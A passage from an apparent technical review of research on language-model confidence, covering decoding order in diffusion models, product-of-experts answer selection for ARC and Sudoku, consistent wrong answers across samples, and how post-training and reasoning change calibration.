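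The same problem appeared in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. On 200 sums with a chain of 28 nines, it got 183 right when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and all 200 right when it started with the units. In 15 of the 17 failures, the digit after the chain was wrong, and the model had given these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96. But it solved only 97 of the sums when it filled in the digits in random order, so choosing by confidence still worked much better than choosing at random.

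Kim and No found a similar weakness in mazes, where the model marks the path from start to goal. In mazes with a corridor of at least 60 cells, the standard model solved 93% when it filled the most confident cell first and 100% when it eliminated dead ends first. PUMA's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 98.5% with the same change, and PAPL's from 56% to 100%. For the standard model, though, eliminating dead ends first was slightly worse on the sets of mazes with shorter minimum corridor lengths.

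On two other tasks, the problem lay more in training than in the order. ListOps requires a model to evaluate nested operations. At the greatest depth in the training data, the standard model solved 99.6% of problems, PUMA 83% and PAPL 46.6%. Evaluating the inner operations first did not consistently help. In Countdown, a model combines four numbers to reach a target. PUMA had trouble starting a solution. It solved 31.7% of these puzzles, compared with 53% for the standard model, but solved 99.2% when given half the tokens of a correct solution.

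Sudoku was the exception. On a collection of very hard puzzles, PUMA raised the share of blank cells filled correctly from 62.9% to 75.3%. Choosing cells by confidence also did better overall than random order or two orders taken from a Sudoku solver. Kim and No suggest that confident predictions in Sudoku provide reliable constraints. When the visible digits in a cell's row, column and box leave only one possibility, filling that cell narrows the options for others.

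Even in Sudoku, this advantage depends on having such cells. On the hardest 1% of puzzles, the standard model filled 35.7% of blank cells correctly when it started with the cell it was most confident about, and 37% when it filled them in random order. A conventional solver has to make many guesses on these puzzles and go back when one fails. A model that can't revise its digits has to keep its guesses, and its confidence may then reflect a familiar pattern more than a necessary deduction.

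### Do wrong digits sit in confident cells?

If a model can revise its digits, the obvious plan is to revise the least confident ones. Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, an October preprint, compared this with revising cells at random. Their model fills the whole grid, hides some of the cells and predicts them again. It repeats this several times, then moves on to a stage in which it hides fewer cells. The table shows accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles for different limits on the number of revisions per stage, with the average number of model runs per puzzle in brackets:

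| Limit per stage | Hiding random cells | Hiding low-confidence cells |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.8% (1,050) | 68.7% (751) |
| 64 | 85.4% (2,412) | 69.5% (1,356) |
| 256 | 97.5% (5,742) | 69.6% (3,271) |

Revising the cells where the model was least confident worked slightly better at the lowest limit but barely improved at higher limits. This suggests that the model was relatively confident in some wrong digits and so never reconsidered them.

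Hiding low-confidence cells might also get stuck because it lacks variety, regardless of where the mistakes are. The model always writes its most probable digit, so hiding the same cells again gives the same grid, and the procedure leaves a stage early if the same grid appears several times in a row. Less computation alone can't explain the gap, because hiding low-confidence cells used 3,271 runs at the highest limit and still did much worse than hiding random cells with 2,412.

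The rules of Sudoku offer some support for the first explanation. In the last stages, only a few cells are hidden, and they would usually be easy to fill in if all the visible digits were right. A mistake that survives many late revisions therefore probably involves a wrong digit that stayed visible because it had higher confidence than the hidden cells, though its probability was not necessarily close to 1. Recording the confidence of every wrong cell before each revision would test this directly.

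Kim and No's addition experiments come closer to such a test. Revising digits that the PUMA model had written with low confidence raised its accuracy on long chains only from 90.1% to 90.9%. Kim and No then hid each digit of the finished answer in turn, measured its probability given all the others, and revised the least probable one. This raised accuracy to 99.9%, because the wrong digits had high confidence when the model wrote them but low probability given the rest of the answer.

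The same check barely helped in mazes, raising PUMA's accuracy from 67.5% to 68.5%. Wrong maze cells often form a continuous stretch, so when the model rechecks one, its wrong neighbours still support the mistake. A digit or label can therefore fit its surroundings well because they contain the same error.

In Zhou and colleagues' method, confidence was a poor way to decide which digits no longer needed checking, but it did help build mostly correct grids for training. They trained the model on partly filled grids that it had produced itself. Accuracy was 97.5% when the model first filled the cells it was most confident about during training, and 85.5% when it filled random cells, because filling random cells left more mistakes in the partial grids.

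### Looking at an ARC grid from several sides

Left-to-right models can't choose which cell to fill first, but rotating a puzzle changes which cell comes first. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) applies this to ARC puzzles. A rule that turns one grid into another should still work when all the grids are rotated, reflected or consistently recoloured, so a model that has found the rule should give the correct answer a high probability in every version.

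Their method first trains an 8-billion-parameter language model further on the examples in each puzzle. The model then searches 16 altered versions of the puzzle for every answer grid with a probability above 9% in at least one of them. This gave an average of nine candidates per puzzle. Finally, the model computes each candidate's probability in 16 new versions, and the method multiplies these together:

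$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{16} p_j(s)$$

Here $p_j(s)$ is the probability of candidate *s* in version *j*, with *s* rotated, reflected and recoloured to match that version. The two highest-scoring candidates become the two guesses that ARC allows.

Multiplying probabilities penalizes an answer that has a low probability in even one version of the puzzle. Suppose candidate A has a probability of 0.6 in three versions and 0.001 in a fourth, while candidate B has 0.3 in all four. A has the higher average, 0.45 compared with 0.30, but B wins because its product is 0.0081, which is 37.5 times A's product of 0.000216.

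Franzen and colleagues compared four ways to combine the probabilities on 400 puzzles from the first version of ARC. Newer models have since nearly solved this version, so the scores matter here only as a comparison of selection rules. The correct grid was among the candidates in 76% of puzzles, and the last column shows how often each rule then selected it:

| Selection rule | Puzzles solved | When the correct grid was a candidate |
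|---|---|---|
| Highest probability in any version | 63.5% | 84% |
| Average probability | 66.6% | 88% |
| Lowest probability in any version | 68.8% | 91% |
| Product of probabilities | 71.6% | 94% |

A reasonably high probability in every orientation was the strongest evidence that an answer was correct, and a high probability in only one was the weakest. Puzzle difficulty can't explain the difference, because each rule compares candidate answers to the same puzzle. When the model writes a grid from left to right, an early cell may depend on cells it hasn't written yet. A wrong guess there can lead the model to assign high probabilities to the cells that follow, and a different orientation may expose the mistake.

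Franzen and colleagues also give a theorem in support of the product. Take the geometric mean of each candidate's probabilities and divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to 1. With *m* versions, a true distribution *P* and a combined distribution $\bar{P}$, the error measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar{P}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{KL}(P \,\|\, p_j) + \log Z$$

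*Z* is never above 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative. The combined distribution is therefore at least as good, on average, as a version picked at random, and better whenever the versions disagree.

The theorem doesn't show that multiplying is better than averaging. Suppose two versions give candidate A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and candidate B the remaining 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging gives A 0.65, while the normalized geometric mean gives it 0.71. The geometric mean has the smaller error only if A is correct. The case for multiplying over averaging therefore depends on the experiment.

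Franzen and colleagues also tried the method on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles with a smaller model. It solved 53% of them. Whenever the correct grid was among the candidates, the product selected it. They explain that an invalid Sudoku is easy to recognize, so a wrong grid rarely looks plausible in every version.

Errors are harder to detect in ARC puzzles because a wrong rule can still produce a neat, consistent grid. If the correct rule is to copy the most common shape and the model copies the largest one, rotating or recolouring the puzzle won't expose the error, since the largest shape remains the largest. All 16 versions also come from the same model, so they can share its errors. Lowering the search threshold to 0.5% raised the average number of candidates from 9 to 85, and the correct grid was among them in 83.5% of puzzles. But choosing by the product solved only 71.8%, almost the same as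 before.

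## Why do models settle firmly on wrong answers?

A vote among several runs can return the right answer even when most runs are wrong, if the wrong runs are split among enough different answers that the right one is still the most common. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly on 30% of runs and differ only in how their errors are spread. The first gives one wrong answer on 50% of runs and another on 20%, while the second gives seven different wrong answers on 10% of runs each. With 100 samples per model, majority voting returns a wrong answer for the first model about 99% of the time and the right answer for the second about 99% of the time.

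The usual measures of spread are misleading here, because the first model, which settles on a wrong answer, looks more certain than the second, whose vote is right. The first has an entropy of 1.49 bits and an agreement of about 0.5, compared with 2.85 bits and about 0.3 for the second.

Althoubi measures the spread of the errors alone with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

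$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Subtracting one prevents the formula from pairing a sample with itself. With many samples, the index for the two models approaches

$$\left(\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^2 = 0.59 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 7 \times \left(\tfrac{0.1}{0.7}\right)^2 = 0.14$$

An index of 1 would mean that every wrong run gives the same answer.

### How common are confident errors?

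In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They compared each model's answer at a temperature of zero with 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent only if all 16 had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Faulty answer keys may contribute to this, because a better model would consistently give a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

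For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and only 0.46 when they were self-consistent. Across all eight pairings of model and dataset in this test, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent wrong answers and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. If a model has given the same wrong answer 16 times, its semantic entropy over ten more samples will be close to zero, and hardly any right answer can have a lower value. The results for other signals are more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't use those signals to sort the errors. The AUROC of the average token probability fell from 0.65–0.86 on inconsistent errors to 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent ones. The researchers also asked the model whether its answer was true, and the AUROC of the probability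 it gave to "true" fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

These errors are much more common on some tasks than others. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks, usually with ten samples per question. Among questions that a model answered with false information, the share on which all samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

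The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated the same mistake. The researchers grouped answers by comparing their vector representations, so two long summaries of the same company could fall into the same group even if their figures differed. For GPT-5.4 on these summaries, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, but a measure based on degrees of similarity reached 0.75. The summaries therefore seem to have differed in ways that the grouping missed.

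Token probabilities helped identify some false answers even when all samples for a question had the same meaning. Among these questions, median token uncertainty was higher for false answers than for answers without false information on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the false answers, depending on the dataset, had less token uncertainty than the median answer without false information. That share would be 50% if token uncertainty were unrelated to whether an answer was false.

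When a model assigns high probability to the tokens in its answer, it often gives the same answer when sampled again. In the preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to which instruction-trained models had given an average token probability of at least 0.95. They then sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept producing the same invented answer, so repeated sampling had little chance of exposing the error.

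### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%).

GPT-4.1's majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, and requiring high agreement barely reduced that rate. It reduced the error rate more for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, from 48% to 36% on the same questions. In an exploratory test of Claude models on 48 questions, with ten samples each, high-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7.

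The data are limited because participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the experiment with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 compared with 0.82), although both answered 48% correctly. The test was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement predicted correctness less well than GPT-4.1 mini's. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer key, which would make confident errors seem more common than they are.

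### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can be confidently wrong about a fact that it can recall in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, both at temperature zero and across repeated samples. They then put a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test, and includes a few deliberate spelling mistakes. A wrong answer after either introduction couldn't be due to missing knowledge.

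The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. In some of these cases, though, the model was not very certain. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of its errors with the child's introduction exceeded it. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

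Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the same questions produced confident errors with both introductions. For Llama-3.1 on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, 27% of the questions that had a confident error with either introduction had one with both. Random selections of the same size from all the errors overlapped by about 4%, so confident errors are not just noise. But some questions may lead to high certainty whatever the introduction or answer, so the overlap doesn't prove that these errors have a cause of their own.

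These results depend on each prompt having its own answer distribution. A model can put most of its probability on the right answer when a question is asked alone, but on a wrong answer when the same question follows a story about a child's homework.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off shows how reasoning affects the spread of errors. The table gives the average collision index on each benchmark:

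| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. This would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries if the comparisons were independent coin flips, but they aren't fully independent because both models come from the same family and answered the same questions. Four of the ten differences have 95% intervals that include zero, so the evidence comes more from the consistent direction than from any single benchmark.

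Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, which complicates the comparison. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it. Those 25 were probably harder and might have had more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had only seven such problems, too few to include. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning, by a median of 0.12, almost the same as the 0.13 in the full data.

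Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer different answers. Based on the accuracies, the model gave about 620 wrong responses without reasoning and about 170 with it.

On MATH-500, majority voting over eight samples removed about 25% of errors in both the four models with reasoning and the four without. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.1 percentage points in the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 in the others, because they had fewer errors to correct. An earlier version of the paper claimed that voting helped the reasoning models less, as it should if their errors coincide more often. Althoubi withdrew that claim and also dropped a measure based on how often all eight answers were wrong, because it too depends on accuracy.

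A more direct test used only questions where at least one run was right but most were wrong. Voting found the right answer to 9.8% of these questions for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is consistent with the collision results but could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In the paired comparisons, fewer than half the runs were right on an average of 36.9% of questions without reasoning and 13.6% with it, so reasoning left far fewer questions on which the spread of errors could affect the vote.

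High agreement can also become more trustworthy when a model gives more correct answers, even if its wrong answers match each other more often. In Ding's data, high-agreement answers from GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA were wrong 39% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 28% of the time with it.

### Why do separate runs make the same mistake?

The simplest explanation to test is that models prefer options in certain positions. In the shuffling experiment mentioned earlier, Ding ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct for 12 of them, using the original option order and two random ones. The majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D about 15% of the time, well below the 25% of an even split, regardless of which answer was there.

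The smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, but the confidence intervals for those two figures overlap. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters can't explain these drops on its own, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order. Chance or something specific to that order must also have contributed. Position also can't fully explain why the collision index was higher with reasoning, since the index also rose on mathematics problems without answer options.

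Another possible cause is a wrong procedure that a model applies on every run. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price of $100 and then another 20% off the reduced price. A model that adds the two discounts will answer $60 every time, although the correct price is $64. Random arithmetic errors would produce different wrong prices. The best evidence for this cause is the carry shortcut in Kim and No's addition experiments, where the researchers knew the correct rule.

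Evidence from ordinary questions is less direct. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply a concept across related prompts, and how often they repeat known medical mistakes when the same situation appears in different forms. More consistent models repeated the mistakes more often, even after the analysis accounted for their benchmark scores. But within a single model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes on it, so the result doesn't show that consistent use of a wrong procedure caused any particular error.

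A familiar format can also make false details easy to write. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that models produced invented citations with lower token entropy than real ones. They suggest that a model can easily fill in a plausible author and year, whereas recalling a real reference involves less common details. Their test had only 200 questions, and few of them involved citations. It also measured token entropy rather than agreement across runs, so a model could have invented a different citation each time.

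The log-loss argument makes misconceptions in the training text another plausible cause. If models from different companies learn from similar text, they should then share some mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
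| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The difference is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Shared misconceptions, wrong answer keys, or options that look attractive to anyone with incomplete knowledge could explain it. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, including one where they all chose D and the keyed answer is B.

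Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Those questions include some that the larger model answered correctly, whereas Ding's percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. Two models are also less likely to give the same answer in free text than when choosing among four options. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but test neither. Researchers could test the first directly by changing how often a false claim appears in the training text and then measuring the model's answers.

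Althoubi suggests that a trace commits a model to an answer early, but this is untested. Early commitment alone also wouldn't explain why runs agree, because each could commit to a different answer, as in the earlier example with 12 and 18. Something must also lead most runs to commit to the same wrong answer. Cutting many traces at the same early point and comparing the model's most likely answer after each would show when this happens.

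More reasoning doesn't always sharpen the answer distribution, either. Althoubi cites a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to keep reasoning past the point where it would normally stop increased the entropy of its answers and lowered their accuracy.

### Checking the answer with a second model

The small overlap between the two models' errors led Tan and colleagues to use a second model as a check. They first trained a probe on the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. They then gave the question and answer to another model and trained a second probe on that model's internal states. The combined error score is

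$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

where the two *s* values are the probes' scores and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers chose using separate validation data.

On self-consistent errors, the first probe alone had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 when trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. Adding the second model raised the range to 0.81–0.93 and improved the AUROC in all eight pairings of model and dataset. When the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised the range from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Self-consistent errors remained harder to detect than inconsistent ones in every case.

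Part of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which gives no weight to the smaller model's internal states. Someone who can run the larger model could instead have it answer the question, but Tan and colleagues don't report how well that would work. Greater knowledge may not be the only reason, though, because a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, smaller than the model it was checking, still raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

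This method needs marked answers for training and access to the internal states of at least one model, which most commercial services don't provide. It is also likely to miss errors that both models share. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports the related finding that models grading answers without an answer key agreed with human experts mainly on questions the models could have answered correctly themselves.

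A model's internal states don't always show early on that an answer will be wrong, either. Huang and colleagues converted the states at each layer into a distribution over the next token. When final confidence was high, the top token usually settled only in the last 15% of the layers, whether the answer was right or wrong, and the two groups looked similar until then. Tan and colleagues' probes had some success, so the states must contain information about errors, but a layer's top token doesn't reveal all of it.

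### Asking the question in other words

Rewording a question can expose an error that appears only with a particular phrasing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested questions with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which added hints. If any of these changes produced the right answer, the paper concluded that the model could access the relevant knowledge.

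They call an error a confabulation if no version of the question produces a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues used the same word for wrong answers that change from run to run. The two definitions can overlap, because wrong answers that differ with every paraphrase also meet the newer one. Meeting the newer definition therefore doesn't mean that a model always makes the same mistake.

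About ten paraphrases were enough to reproduce most of the labels from the full set of 30. But even among the errors that rewording could correct, the median share of paraphrases with a right answer was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. If each paraphrase has an independent 13% chance of success, all ten will fail about a quarter of the time. The label is also less meaningful on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in ten attempts 94% of the time.

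When a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, the answer is doubtful, but someone without the answer key can't tell from the changes which answer is right. If only 13% of the paraphrases produce the right answer, a majority vote may well choose a wrong one. Rewording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as Simhi and colleagues' introductions did, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

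Kim and colleagues found that methods for correcting errors worked much better when some rewording could produce the right answer. For the remaining errors, a model's internal states were more informative than its output. A widespread misconception would be especially hard to detect, because every paraphrase might produce the same false answer, and a second model trained on similar text might rate it as correct.

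## How does training after pretraining change what sharpness means?

The chat models most people use have gone through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and often to reason before it answers. Post-training usually raises accuracy but tends to make a model's distributions sharper than its accuracy justifies. Writing out a reasoning trace also changes sharpness, and the effect depends on which distribution a study measures.

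### Base models that answer directly

According to the log-loss argument, pretraining should remove errors in confidence that a network can easily correct. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what such a correction involves when many wordings share one meaning. Take a base model that, as in the earlier example, gives its most common answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. On one of these questions the most common answer is Paris, and the model can start its response in three ways:

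| First token | Current probability | Chance that the response names Paris | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 |

Lowering the total probability of Paris from 0.7 to 0.6 means multiplying its odds by 0.64. The new probability of each first token *t* is then proportional to

$$p(t)\,\bigl[1 - g(t) + 0.64\,g(t)\bigr]$$

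where *p(t)* is the old probability and *g(t)* is the chance that a response starting with *t* names Paris. The network can make this correction only if it can work out that 60% of responses starting with "It's" will name Paris. It doesn't have to know whether Paris is the right answer.

This is why the theory predicts calibration over meanings for short direct answers but not for long calculations. It also doesn't predict this calibration for models trained with an objective other than log loss.

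Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a reasoning trace. The researchers drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of responses that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

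Many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that was fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimization. Pretraining and fine-tuning on example responses both use log loss. Direct preference optimization instead trains a model to favour the preferred one of two responses, and its loss doesn't reward true probabilities.

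### Weak majorities that are usually right

Base models became underconfident on the mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, although many samples disagreed with it. Suppose that on every problem, 60% of a model's samples reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The majority vote is then always right, but agreement is only 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.4. Agreement does match the accuracy of a single sample, which is also 60%. The model is therefore underconfident if a user takes the majority vote, but not if the user takes a single sample.

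According to the theory, training leaves this error in place because the network could correct it only by finding the majority answer before writing out any steps. This holds even though the correction would lower the log loss by up to 0.51 nats per problem in this example.

To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to produce the model's own distribution of final answers directly from the question. Where the training worked badly, the original model was also poorly calibrated. Nearly all of those cases involved reasoning, so the correlation could reflect some other effect of reasoning. The exception is stronger evidence for the explanation, because the smallest model had both problems when it answered in full sentences without a reasoning trace.

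Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problem set, so reasoning doesn't always shift calibration in the same direction.

### Why a reward for being right favours certainty

Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions in a group where A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. If it answers A with probability *p*, its average reward is

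$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, whereas log loss is lowest at 0.6:

| Probability of A | Average reward | Average log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.60 | infinite |

The difference comes from how strongly each question changes the model's scores. Under log loss, if *p* is the model's probability for A, a question whose answer is A raises A's score in proportion to $1-p$, and one whose answer is B lowers it in proportion to *p*. These changes balance when $0.6(1-p) = 0.4p$, at $p = 0.6$. With the reward, the average change is proportional to $p(1-p)$ whichever answer is correct. Six changes in favour of A therefore outweigh four in favour of B at every *p*, which moves *p* towards 1, although the changes become small near 1 and training may end before *p*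 reaches it.

After enough of this training, answers from sharper distributions may still be right more often than answers from flatter ones, but the sharpness may no longer indicate how much more often. Some versions of reinforcement learning penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, which would limit the sharpening.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, make a similar argument about the answer-token distribution. They say that even a calibrated probability of 0.7 would keep rising each time the model earned a reward, but they don't test this on a calibrated model. In their experiments, they trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task, either by fine-tuning on the right answers or by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for two of the models on CommonsenseQA,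 a multiple-choice test:

| Training | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B ECE | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

The starting models, which had apparently been through post-training before their release, were already overconfident, so reinforcement learning did not create the overconfidence here. Calibration error fell a little during reinforcement learning, mainly because accuracy rose while nearly all the confidences stayed close to 1. The comparison with fine-tuning is not a clean test of the reward argument, because the fine-tuned models answered directly while the others reasoned first. A reasoning trace can raise the answer token's probability without any further training.

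### Swapping the reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues tested what the answer token's probability measures by giving three models the wrong reasoning. When a model had answered a question with near certainty, they replaced the model's reasoning trace with one from a different question in the same dataset. The new trace led to a different option, and the models switched to that option in 92% to 99% of cases on CommonsenseQA and in 92% to 100% on a task of judging whether a message is safe. After the switch, the answer token's probability was again very close to 1.

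The probability measured how clearly the reasoning trace pointed to an option, not how likely that option was to be right, since it didn't drop when the trace didn't fit the question. The swap is an extreme case, because a model would rarely write a trace about a completely different question. The network may also still have information about the conflict, even though the answer token's probability doesn't reflect it.

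Ordinary traces had nearly the same effect. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses. They conclude that reinforcement learning has no calibrated traces to favour. But a reward that depends only on the final answer wouldn't favour calibrated traces even if they existed.

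*The Cost of Reasoning* tested a more natural change. On open-ended questions about images, it masked every mention of the model's final answer in the reasoning trace and recalculated the answer's probability. It then scored how well this probability separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Masking the answer raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so explicit mentions of the answer seem to cause much of the drop in score with reasoning. On a mathematics dataset, however, masking random tokens made the score much worse, which suggests that masking can also remove information the model needs.

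### Reasoning can improve agreement

The same study compared calibration with and without reasoning in four post-trained vision-language models on four datasets. Averaging its results over the 16 pairings gives the following calibration errors:

| Confidence measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.245 | 0.322 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.337 | 0.236 |

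Reasoning made the answer tokens' probability less calibrated in 13 of the 16 pairings, but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16. Higher accuracy explains only some of the improvement. When Qwen3-VL-8B identified pet breeds from photographs, reasoning lowered the accuracy of its majority answer from 79.2% to 76.8%, yet the calibration error of agreement fell from 0.143 to 0.103.

This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reasoning harms the calibration of agreement in base models. Both results could occur if different reasoning traces lead to different answers, which would lower agreement relative to the accuracy of the vote. A calibrated base model would then become underconfident, while an overconfident post-trained model would move closer to calibration. Agreement among answers produced with reasoning was the better measure here, but its average error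 of 0.236 is still too large for it to be a reliable probability.

### Does falling entropy track the true answer?

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect of post-training. At regular points along a reasoning trace, they had the model complete the solution 16 times, then used the final answers to estimate the answer entropy and the probability of the true answer. They then correlated the entropy with the negative logarithm of that probability. A positive correlation means that the true answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls, which is roughly what the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption requires.

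They tested sixteen models on GSM8K, on the algebra problems in MATH, on a set of simpler arithmetic problems, and on multiple-choice science questions. (The science benchmark is also called ARC, but has nothing to do with the grid puzzles.) Six of the models came in both a base and an instruction-trained version:

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, trained | MATH, base | MATH, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
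| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

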